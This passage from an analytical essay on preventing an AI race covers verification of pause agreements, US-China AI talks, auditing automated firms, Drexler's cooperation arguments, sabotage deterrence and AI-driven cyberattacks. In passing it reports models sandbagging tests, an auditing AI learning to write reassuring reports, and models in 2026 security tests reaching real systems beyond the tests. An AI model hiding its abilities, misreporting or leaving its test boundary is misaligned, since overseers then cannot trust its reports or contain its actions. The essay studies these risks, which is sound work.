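An agreement in the near future would probably have to rely on the approach in the last row. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the United States and China lead a halt to the most dangerous AI development. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to AI chips, while member states developed tamper-resistant mechanisms to replace some inspections. The proposal covers any cluster more powerful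 than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would have to visit many sites. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information.

The cost of monitoring also affects how long an agreement can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in advanced AI during which computing power keeps growing. A secret project then needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, leaving the other side less time to respond. In one calibration, halving the cost of monitoring extends the period in which cooperation is possible to almost 32 months.

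### The talks between the United States and China

The two governments with the most advanced AI have agreed to far less than this. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, around the time of President Xi's visit to Washington. The official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), establish a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The quoted passages do not mention verification. Each government would decide for itself what to report, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

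Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

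The promise would be hard to verify even if the two governments spelled it out. An inspector would need to know whether an officer had really considered a machine's recommendation or had just pressed a button. The evidence would be inside the weapons and command systems that states guard most closely. A rule about training runs in large data centres would be easier to check.

### If the cryptography fails

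Most of these schemes need cryptography that neither side can break. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and did not publish their methods. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which rest on different mathematics, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two very common families of methods.

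The joint statement does not discuss verification, but the consequences for it are fairly clear. Chips with confidential computing sign their reports, generally with elliptic-curve keys. A state that could forge those signatures could make a chip appear to have run a permitted program when it had run a forbidden one. Commitments made with hash functions, which compress data into a short fingerprint, do not depend on RSA or elliptic curves, so they may remain secure. Secrets encrypted today could be exposed later, because a rival can store them now and read them once it learns how. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that adversaries already collect encrypted information for this purpose.

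Engineers can replace the vulnerable methods, but the replacements may fail too. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that researchers using the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats the ability to change algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness. Quick changes are harder with verification hardware, since both sides would have to inspect it again after each one.

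The weaknesses also create a diplomatic difficulty, because two American companies found them, told the American government and restricted everyone else's access to the details. If the Americans offered a Chinese official a cryptographic guarantee, the official would have good reason to wonder what other weaknesses they knew about. Harack and colleagues suggest running both of their approaches in parallel, so that a verdict would not depend on a single source of trust. This would help if the two approaches also used different mathematics.

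### A hundred questions a month

Critch's Production Web calls for oversight of companies, and the same tools could in principle provide it. For example, an automated company might make machine parts and take two million decisions a month without human help. An auditor from a government or a private firm could be allowed to run up to 100 queries a month on its records. The queries would run inside a secure boundary, a filter would reject any that ask for product designs or customers' names, and the auditor would see only the answers.

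She could use all 100 for spot checks, each testing whether a randomly chosen decision broke a rule. If 1% of the decisions break the rule, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If only one decision in a thousand does, the chance is about 10%, and a year of checks raises it to 70%. She would almost certainly miss a single disastrous decision, such as a purchase of the last water rights in the valley, because she checks only one decision in 20,000 each month.

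Questions about totals reveal far more. With one question covering all two million decisions, she can learn how much water the company used, how many orders a person approved, or what share of revenue came from households. If the household share fell from 40% to 10% in a year, she would see the company shifting away from human customers even though every sale was legal.

But totals can also reveal secrets. If she asks how much the company spent on steel, then asks again with one supplier left out, she can subtract the second answer from the first to get the value of that supplier's contract. The filter would have to block such pairs of questions, or the system could add small random errors to its answers. This second method, called differential privacy, mathematically limits what anyone can infer about a single record.

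Next she asks what the company is trying to achieve. In Critch's story no document contains the answer, because the objective is encoded in the software's numerical parameters. The company could honestly send her the parameters, its founding charter or an explanation written by its management software. She still couldn't tell from any of these whether the company would leave a town enough water when using that water itself would be more profitable. Cryptography could prove that the explanation came from the software that runs the company, but not that the explanation is correct.

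She would do better to test the software by running a copy of it, inside the boundary, through simulated droughts in which the town and the company's cooling plant need the same water. If the copy outbids the town in 30 of 40 trials, she has learned something important that the company itself may not have known. If it never outbids the town, she can be 95% confident only that it would do so in fewer than about 7% of such cases. Even that assumes that real droughts resemble the simulated ones and that the software cannot distinguish between them. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test, among the open problems of evaluation.

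An AI system inside the boundary could read all two million decisions, as in Drexler's pattern discovery, and so avoid the limit of 100 questions. It would still need a description of what to look for, and someone would have to make sure it was not learning to produce reassuring reports the way the auditors in Christiano's story did.

Some important facts would not appear in any one company's records. Suppose a mining company sells ore to a steelmaker, the steelmaker sells steel to a machine builder, and the machine builder sells most of its machines to the mining company. Each has paying customers and passes its audit. An auditor has to combine all three companies' records to see how little of their output reaches people. Secure multi-party computation could calculate that share without revealing any company's order book to anyone else. This may be the most valuable use of structured transparency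 against a production web.

The figure would be only as accurate as the list of firms it was based on, and a firm could distort it by moving its machines to a subsidiary abroad that keeps no shared records. Even with an accurate figure, a board that slowed down first would lose business, unless the companies' programs could prove to one another that they would all slow down together.

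## Whether abundance, uncertainty and strong defence make cooperation stable

A verification system lets rivals check that an agreement is holding, but it does not give them a reason to want one. Drexler thinks advanced AI will supply the reason. He set out his case in essays that appeared between August 2024 and May 2025, by the dates in the archive of his newsletter *AI Prospects*, and later drew them together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. The case has three premises and a conclusion:

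1. AI will greatly expand people's capacity to design, build and deploy things, so the total of available resources could grow many times over, perhaps a thousandfold.
2. No state can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, and a state that saw itself losing might do something desperate.
3. The same productive capacity could build defences on such a scale that attack would be pointless, and structured transparency would let rivals confirm that the defences were only defences.
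4. Rivals who understand all this will therefore prefer a secure share of the gains to a bid for dominance, though they may compete for years before they change course.

Drexler does not think abundance is enough to make cooperation stable. He writes that it affects what states want but does not make them secure, because a neighbour could still use its wealth against them.

### Sharing a much larger total

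Drexler claims that the prospect of vastly greater resources makes rivals prefer a safe share to a fight over a larger one. He calls this Paretotopian goal alignment, after the Pareto improvement, which is economists' term for a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024) begins with two actors dividing a fixed total, so one's gain is the other's loss. If the total grows by 50%, both can gain, but each still has a strong incentive to grab most of it. Drexler argues that if it grows a thousandfold, the difference between getting 50% and getting 90% looks small from their current position, so they care mainly about getting a substantial share at all.

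He makes the point with diagrams and does not work out when a gamble would pay, but the sums are short. Suppose two parties start with 0.5 each and the total grows from 1 to G. Each values resources logarithmically, which means that every doubling is worth the same to it. A party can accept a safe half of the new total, or gamble on seizing 90% of it. If the gamble fails, the party misses the whole expansion and is back at 0.5. With a chance of success p, the gamble is exactly as good as the safe half when

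p ln(0.9G) + (1 − p) ln(0.5) = ln(0.5G)

which simplifies to p = ln G / ln(1.8G).

- If resources grow by half, p = ln 1.5 / ln 2.7 = 0.405 / 0.993, or about 41%.
- If they grow a thousandfold, p = ln 1000 / ln 1800 = 6.908 / 7.496, or about 92%.

A state with an even chance of success would gamble in the first case and settle in the second, just as Drexler expects.

The answer changes if failure costs less. Suppose the loser keeps 10% of the new total. The condition is then

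p ln(0.9G) + (1 − p) ln(0.1G) = ln(0.5G)

and G cancels, leaving p = ln 5 / ln 9 = 1.609 / 2.197, or about 73%, however much resources grow. Growth has multiplied the winnings, the losses and the safe half by the same factor, so it has no effect on the choice between them.

Failure could also leave the gambler much worse off than at the start. If losing a war left it with 1% of what it originally had, the threshold would be about 90% with modest growth and 95% with enormous growth. The prospect of ruin would then be almost enough to deter the gambler, and abundance would add little.

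| What a failed gamble leaves | Chance of success needed if resources grow by half | Chance needed if they grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the starting resources | 90% | 95% |
| The starting resources | 41% | 92% |
| 10% of the new total | 73% | 73% |

Abundance therefore matters most when the loser survives but misses the expansion, as might happen in a war that destroyed chip factories and power stations but not the countries themselves. Abundance could also make a gamble more tempting. After thousandfold growth, a tenth of the total is 200 times what the loser started with. A state that expected to be left with that much if it lost would need a 73% chance of success, instead of 92%, for the gamble to be worthwhile.

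### What the logarithm leaves out

Under logarithmic utility, moving from half of the total to 90% is worth ln 1.8, or about 0.59 units, whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000. Growth makes this gain smaller only relative to the value of the safe half, which is 0.4 units better than the starting position after growth of 50% and 6.9 units better after thousandfold growth.

Drexler discusses this limit in a footnote. He compares raising someone's annual spending from $100,000 to $200,000 with giving the same person $200 million instead of $100 million. A logarithmic model values the two differences equally, yet most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that the value people put on an outcome depends on their position when they evaluate it. If he is right, the calculations above understate his case, because a government looking ahead from today's position would care even less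 about the step from 50% to 90%.

Drexler's footnote also says that the argument requires decision makers to face what is in effect one choice about the whole expansion, and that a series of small decisions is not the same. This condition is harder to meet, because growth normally arrives in instalments. A thousandfold expansion is roughly ten doublings. If the parties chose afresh at each doubling, and a failed grab lost them only that doubling's growth, the threshold each time would be ln 2 / ln 3.6, or about 54%, instead of 92%. Rivals could turn the expansion into a single choice by agreeing on shares in advance, but they would then have to agree before they had the abundance that was supposed to make them want an agreement.

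Drexler lists several other influences on the choice. Some desires can be satisfied, and a party that had no use for more than 400 units would not care whether it got 500 or 900. Information is also becoming a larger part of what people value, and one person's use of it leaves just as much for others. Status has the opposite effect because not everyone can be ahead, though he thinks great absolute wealth softens this a little by allowing high living standards for all despite large inequalities. He calls the value people place on power over others "problematic" and links it to security.

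Power may deserve more weight than he gives it, because governments do watch relative strength, which decides wars. Suppose a failed bid for dominance cancels the expansion for both parties and returns each to 0.5 out of 1. In logarithmic terms, this is a severe loss. But a government that cares only about its share still holds half, so it has lost nothing, and any chance of success would have justified the attempt.

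### Firms that lose share while the economy grows

In Critch's Production Web, a firm that automates slowly loses customers, and the economy keeps growing without it. The last row of the table fits this situation best, and in that row growth makes no difference.

Even 73% is too optimistic a threshold, because it assumes that somebody guarantees the cautious firm its half of the market. If there is an even chance that its rival will automate anyway and leave it with 10%, a firm that holds back keeps its half only 50% of the time. The condition becomes p ln 9 = 0.5 ln 5, so the firm will gamble on any chance of success above about 37%. If the rival is certain to automate, holding back leaves the firm with 10%, and it should gamble whatever the odds.

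Drexler's argument thus applies to conflicts that could destroy the gains, and applies much less where the losers merely fall behind. As with the river factories, a larger total helps people who own no shares only if some of it reaches them.

### The payoff matrix in "Coercive Cooperation"

In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler assigns numbers to a choice facing two powers. Each can seek either domination or defensive stability, in which verified defences are so widespread that attacking is not worthwhile.

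| | B seeks defensive stability | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A seeks defensive stability** | +95 for each | −100 for A, +100 for B |
| **A seeks domination** | +100 for A, −100 for B | ±100? for each |

The question mark stands for an arms race whose outcome nobody can predict. The small gap between 95 and 100 comes from the abundance argument. Drexler says that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would choose to cooperate. He thinks they don't because they believe defensive stability is technically impossible. Since neither side will accept subordination, an arms race looks like the only realistic option. He calls this a failure of knowledge and imagination.

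But states that knew everything Drexler knows could still end up racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by betraying a cooperative partner, next best when both cooperate, worse when both betray, and worst by cooperating alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a nuclear arms race as the classic example. Drexler's matrix fits the definition as long as the arms race is worth between −100 and 95 on average. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A prefers an uncertain race to certain defeat. Each state therefore does better by seeking domination, whatever the other does. Cooperation would have to depend mostly on the confidence that Drexler mentions in passing.

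His other premises can provide some of it. Say that the arms race is worth 0 on average, and that inspectors have a 10% chance of exposing a secret bid for domination early enough to turn it into an ordinary race. The bid is then worth 90 and cooperation 95, so a state that trusts its rival will cooperate. Trust is still expensive, because the victim of a secret bid can expect −90. If q is the chance that the rival is cheating, cooperation is the better choice only when

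95(1 − q) − 90q > 90(1 − q)

which requires q to be below about 5%. Each state would have to be 95% sure of the other.

If defences are also good enough that the victim of a secret bid ends up at 0, cooperation is worth 95(1 − q), which is more than 90(1 − q) unless betrayal is certain. In this matrix, strong defence does more than inspection or abundance to make cooperation stable, because it removes the fear of being the only one to trust.

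The result also depends on how much a government wants to win. Drexler concedes that the 5-point gap, which counts only material welfare, may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" and the recovery of sacred national soil. If one side valued winning at 150 because it would gain a disputed territory, inspectors would need a 37% chance of catching its bid, up from 5% in the original matrix.

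### Pressing a rival to cooperate

Drexler thinks a state that sees the case for mutual defence should press a rival that does not see it to accept an arrangement that benefits both. The essay's title refers to this pressure. He expects three obstacles on the rival's side: ignorance of what is feasible, military institutions built around winning, and fear that the first state will exploit any concession.

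Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, and others may doubt it because carrying it out would also hurt the state that made it. An example is "If you attack our ally, we'll respond with a nuclear strike." A warning describes what would happen anyway. One state can warn another that a continued arms race will put both at risk of destruction, and open technical studies would let the other check the claim.

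Drexler adds that a rival signals hostile intent if it understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it. This inference is risky, since Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. A weaker state may reject a fair-sounding scheme because it expects to be worse off during the transition. If the stronger state then arms further, as Drexler says it naturally would, it confirms the weaker state's fear.

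### Does uncertainty restrain rivals?

Drexler's *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) gives several reasons to think that uncertainty about the race will last. Experts disagree even about what AI can already do. New algorithms reduce the need for chips, which makes forecasts based on chip counts less reliable. As AI takes over more of its own development, experiments become cheaper and researchers can try less familiar designs. States also don't know what their rivals have stolen or broken into. The Chinese hacking operation known as Volt Typhoon was inside critical American infrastructure for years before its discovery in 2023. Finally, a lead in AI may not bring victory, since new weapons have often performed unpredictably in their first wars.

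Uncertainty restrains a government only if failure would harm it badly. A state that faces the 92% threshold could hardly ever be that sure of success, so uncertainty is a strong reason for it to hold back. It gives a state that faces the 41% threshold no reason to do so.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see the same uncertainty as a cause of war. They accept, citing Drexler, that AI might largely remove scarcity as a source of conflict. But nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts count planes or missiles, so two governments may study the same evidence and each conclude that it would probably win. One of them could also enter a crisis unaware that secret cyberattacks have already compromised its systems. Fear that the balance of power is about to shift has led states into preventive wars before.

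The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. Two governments that each put their chance of success at 60% would both gamble if the threshold were 41%, but neither would if it were 92%. Mutual overconfidence is dangerous mainly when leaders think they could survive a failure.

Uncertainty does less to prevent a race than to prevent a war. A government that can't tell how far ahead its rival is will tend to keep building as insurance. Drexler concedes in *Coercive Cooperation* that seeking deterrence under these conditions becomes indistinguishable in practice from seeking offensive superiority, so the rival can't tell which it is facing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

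Drexler recognises that the uncertainty might end, and thinks this would be dangerous because one side might respond with nuclear weapons if the other became confident of winning. He suggests that it could explode them at high altitude off its rival's coast, and the electromagnetic pulse would destroy data centres far inland without directly killing anyone. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a state would strike, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over work that looked harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

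### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to keep the peace by leaving AI projects open to attack, while Drexler wants to make attack futile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. They argue that no great power would wait quietly while a rival built an AI capable of dominating it. It would escalate step by step:

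1. Spies find out what the rival project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt its training data, model or chips.
3. Open cyberattacks disable its cooling or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles hit the data centres.
5. As a last resort, the state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A government that expects this treatment has little reason to bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the arrangement already exists by default, since data centres above ground cannot be protected from hypersonic missiles and underground ones could take three to five times as long to build. They want states to agree not to fortify data centres. They cite as a precedent the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, because a state that could block a counterattack might be tempted to strike first.

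Provably secure software, the first capability on Drexler's list, would protect AI projects from hackers and so remove one means of sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability under threats of sabotage likewise depends on each side being able to both see and disrupt the other's work. So a state that followed Drexler's advice and secured its software for purely defensive reasons could alarm a rival that had been relying on flaws in that software.

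Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, objects that MAIM's red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them. He also doubts that states would have time to react if AI research began to run itself, because the decisive phase might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put that phase at months to years, and that deterrence can work without exact red lines. For example, American generals have never said precisely how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet rivals appear reluctant to test the threshold.

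In the same essay, Hendrycks and Khoja come quite close to Drexler's position. They describe deterrence as a route to cooperation that puts pressure on reluctant states to accept "stabilizing win-win arrangements", and they expect inspection gradually to supplement spying and sabotage. They still disagree with Drexler about the end state. Two states that had kept the peace through their ability to wreck each other's data centres would have to give up that ability at about the same pace as they built defences. Otherwise, the first to finish its defences would be protected while still able to attack the other.

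Sabotage would do nothing about the Production Web. A state can deter one conspicuous project by threatening its data centre, but it cannot threaten thousands of ordinary companies, including those in its own country, for buying better management software. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an "erosion of control" that closely resembles Critch's story.

### Defence on an overwhelming scale

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), Drexler argues that automated production would make it feasible to deploy defences on a far larger scale than anyone's offensive weapons. He thinks the common question of whether a technology favours attack or defence is misleading, because it assumes that each side deploys its weapons on a similar scale.

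Simple arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose an enemy has 1,000 missiles and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping one. With three interceptors per missile, about eight missiles get through. With six, the expected number falls to 0.06, so there is roughly a 94% chance that none gets through. A state that could build thousands of cheap interceptors would therefore not need each one to be very reliable. But the calculation assumes that the interceptors fail independently, and a decoy that fools one will probably fool all 6,000. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures of this general kind could defeat even a missile shield designed by a superintelligence.

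Drexler takes his account of why defence would calm rivals from Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1978 that the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and states can't tell the difference. Drexler hopes that AI will move the world to the opposite case by designing weapons with precisely limited uses and providing ways to verify those limits.

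This answers the worry behind the 1972 treaty only if both sides build their defences together. Even a defensive system that verifiably cannot attack anyone still protects an owner who has other weapons that can. Drexler therefore calls for coordinated deployment and durable limits on offensive forces. States would have to trust the deployment schedule before they had the security it was meant to provide.

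Drexler makes his most sweeping claim in a footnote to *Coercive Cooperation*, where he presents it as a truism that advanced AI resources, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". His example is an engineered pandemic. Even if nobody could stop one once it had begun, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made the organism. The claim depends almost entirely on the words "properly positioned". In this example, the system would need access to every machine that can make DNA, in every country, and permission to act on what it found. Drexler admits that this immediately suggests a dystopia, and says AI will have to be part of the solution to that problem too.

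### A late change of course

Drexler doesn't expect governments to adopt any of this soon. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* he calls it unrealistic to propose reversing present policies, and recommends preparing for a late pivot, in which states compete for most of the race and then turn to joint defence. He sketches four stages:

1. Analysts study defensive systems that AI could make possible, and experts from rival countries discuss them in unofficial talks. Detailed contingency plans spread through military and diplomatic institutions.
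2. Growing uncertainty forces governments to reconsider their strategy. The earlier talks give official negotiators a starting point, and AI speeds up the planning.
3. Urgency overcomes bureaucratic routine. Verification makes small confidence-building steps possible, and expanded production lets both sides change their forces quickly.
4. The powers keep their independence and their disputes, but the disputes no longer threaten anyone's survival.

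The plan can start in an unfriendly political climate, because only some groups of analysts have to see the value of preparing, and leaders can ignore their work until they need it. In the later essay, Drexler adds that the pivot would suit the arms industry, because contractors and intelligence agencies would have even more work and earlier investments in offensive technology would carry over to defence.

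However, factories that can produce a million defensive drones in a few months could presumably produce offensive ones just as fast, and each side would know this about the other. Drexler replies that defences deployed in large enough numbers, combined with verification, could prevent anyone from deploying new offensive systems. Inspectors would then have to monitor both factories and weapons permanently, and monitor the fastest factories most closely. He thinks that a change of forces might take years, or possibly only months. Whether human institutions could keep up is a separate problem, and firms would have gone on automating throughout the race.

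### Which capabilities come first

The order in which new capabilities arrive matters a great deal to this plan. Although Drexler considers most details of AI progress unpredictable, he is fairly confident about the sequence, because each step depends on earlier ones:

1. **Provably secure software**, because AI is advancing quickly at both programming and proving theorems.
2. **Structured transparency**, which needs software that both sides can trust.
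3. **Enormous productive capacity**, since manufacturing systems are harder to develop than software or sensors.
4. **Rapid deployment and adaptation of new systems at scale**, which depends on that capacity.
5. **Overwhelming deployment of verifiably defensive systems**, which depends on everything before it.

Provably secure software comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a precise specification, for example that no input can make it run an outsider's commands. A simple program called a proof checker checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the code. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* predicts that AI models will increasingly write programs and proofs together. In 2025 Drexler pointed to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, in which a large model splits a theorem into smaller goals and a small model searches for proofs of them that the proof checker Lean will accept. By late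 2026 AI systems had settled famous open problems in mathematics with proofs that Lean accepted.

The ability that the first step depends on has therefore largely arrived. But most of the software that the world runs on is still unproved, and AI has also become very good at breaking into it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. The network's designers had not planted any way in. In April, the best result was still Claude Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network.

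AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber test. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them extra initial access, and no human defenders were trying to stop them. A real attack on an alert company would be harder, but a year earlier a company that followed good practice would not have had to worry about a $168 attack of this quality.

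The October emergency over PHP, a programming language used by some 70% of websites, turned out better for defenders. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had found several bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, turned flaws more than a decade old into working attacks and reported them to the foundation that maintains PHP. The fixes came out on 21 October, and the feared mass break-ins largely did not happen.

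In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's view that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did. The lead was worryingly short. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the fixes were available, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw such attempts. When the fixes arrived, people who ran websites spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had been installed.

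Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen AI help both defenders and attackers. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the agency's chief executive said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. Three weeks later the agency said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, though Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) notes that none of them used a new kind of weakness.

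These events do not refute Drexler's sequence, which orders five useful capabilities but does not say that attackers will wait for the first. They do show that the first step requires both proving software correct and replacing the old software. AI can already do much of the hard intellectual work of the proofs. But the old software has to be replaced by millions of separate owners, many of whom do not know what they are running, and an attacker needs only one of them to be late. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, also argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

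Proofs also cover only what the specification covers, so a program proved correct will still let in anyone who has the right password. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Martin reports that in most cases they used basic means, such as passwords left exposed.

For states, the most dangerous period is probably between the writing of secure software and its installation. Structured transparency depends on trustworthy software, and so do the command systems of the defensive weapons that Drexler wants to deploy last. Until both sides have replaced their current software, each has to assume that the other might be able to read its inspection records or disable its defences. This kind of uncertainty works against Drexler's second premise, because it gives a state in a crisis a reason to use its weapons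 while they still work.

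## Building AI systems and institutions that cooperate

Even if a late turn to joint defence ended the arms race, firms in every country would still lose customers if they automated slowly. Critch proposes mechanism design, which would change the rules under which the firms compete. A standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. No bidder gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them, so the seller learns what bidders would pay without trusting them to be honest.

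Critch complained in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that hardly anyone was doing comparable technical work on AI catastrophe. Social scientists had described most of the dangerous group processes, and engineers who build systems of interacting AI agents seldom thought about extinction.

### Methods that governments could later demand

Critch had explained what he wanted from computer scientists a few months earlier, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). About half his motivation was a worry that alignment research, which usually concerns one person and one AI system, would not make a society of many people and many systems safe. Small failures add up in such a society, as he later argued to Christiano.

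He gave each of ten research fields a score out of 10 for how much it would help, and called the scores entirely subjective. Accountability and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) each got 8. Computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can combine many people's preferences into one decision, got 7. Preference learning, which teaches a system what people want, got 1.

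The scores reflect a theory about how research changes company behaviour. When the public or a legislature demands something of AI companies, the companies can reply that nobody knows how to do it. That reply is much harder to believe once a researcher has published a method. Critch therefore urged computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start on the solutions, without exaggerating how complete they were. Such work doesn't relieve competitive pressure by itself, but a cooperative mechanism generally has to exist before a government can require firms to use it.

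Critch praised *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) for bringing the two groups of researchers together. The paper proposed a field devoted to AI that helps people and machines improve their joint welfare, and it divides the necessary skills into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In one of its examples, a driver in heavy traffic wants to cross several lanes, and a second driver would make room in her lane if she knew that the first would keep moving and not stay there. The two may understand each other perfectly and still fail, because the first driver cannot make the promise believable. Firms that would like to automate more slowly have the same difficulty.

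### Programs that read each other's code

Software might be able to make more believable promises than people can, because others can read its code. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a prisoner's dilemma between two computer programs. The programs play once, and each either cooperates or defects. A program gets a better result by defecting, whatever the other does. Before choosing, each program receives the other's complete source code and may search every mathematical proof of up to k characters for one that shows what the other will do.

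Two simple programs behave in opposite ways:

- The cautious program defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".
- The trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. They call it CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection".

If k is large enough, two copies of the cautious program cooperate with each other, and two copies of the trusting program defect. This may be surprising, because to predict its opponent, a program has to work out what the opponent will prove about it, which depends on what it will prove about the opponent, and so on. It seems that both searches must end without finding a proof, so that the cautious programs defect and the trusting programs cooperate. When Critch and colleagues put the cautious case to about 100 computer science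 graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the programs would defect.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It concerns statements for which a proof would guarantee the truth of the statement. If a proof system can establish "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", the theorem says that it can also prove X. This sounds like getting something for nothing, but for most statements the system cannot establish the first part. For the cautious programs it can, because their code makes it true. Let X be the statement "both programs cooperate". The argument then runs as follows:

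1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. A short enough proof of X would therefore make X true, and anyone with the code can prove that this is so.
2. Logicians have a standard way to write a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If there is a proof of S, then both programs cooperate."
3. Suppose someone had a proof of S. They could check it, which would establish that S has a proof. Combined with what S states, this would give them a proof of X.
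4. By step 1, a proof of X makes both programs cooperate. So if there is a proof of S, both programs cooperate. That is exactly what S states, so the reasoning up to this point is a proof of S.
5. Since S has a proof, it follows that both programs cooperate. This completes a proof of X, which the programs can find and act on.

The self-referring sentence replaces the endless chain of predictions with a finite argument. Real programs also need the argument to fit within their limit, so Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem for proofs of bounded length. If p[k] is the statement that two cautious programs with limit k cooperate, and □ₖ means "there is a proof of at most k characters that", step 1 becomes

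□ₖ p[k] → p[k]

The proof system can prove this line for every k, so the bounded theorem gives a proof of p[k] for every k above some threshold.

The same steps work for two trusting programs with "defect" in place of "cooperate", and these programs also bring about the outcome they try to prove. Each defects if it finds a proof that the other will defect, so there is a short proof that both defect. They find it and defect, without ever reaching their default of cooperating.

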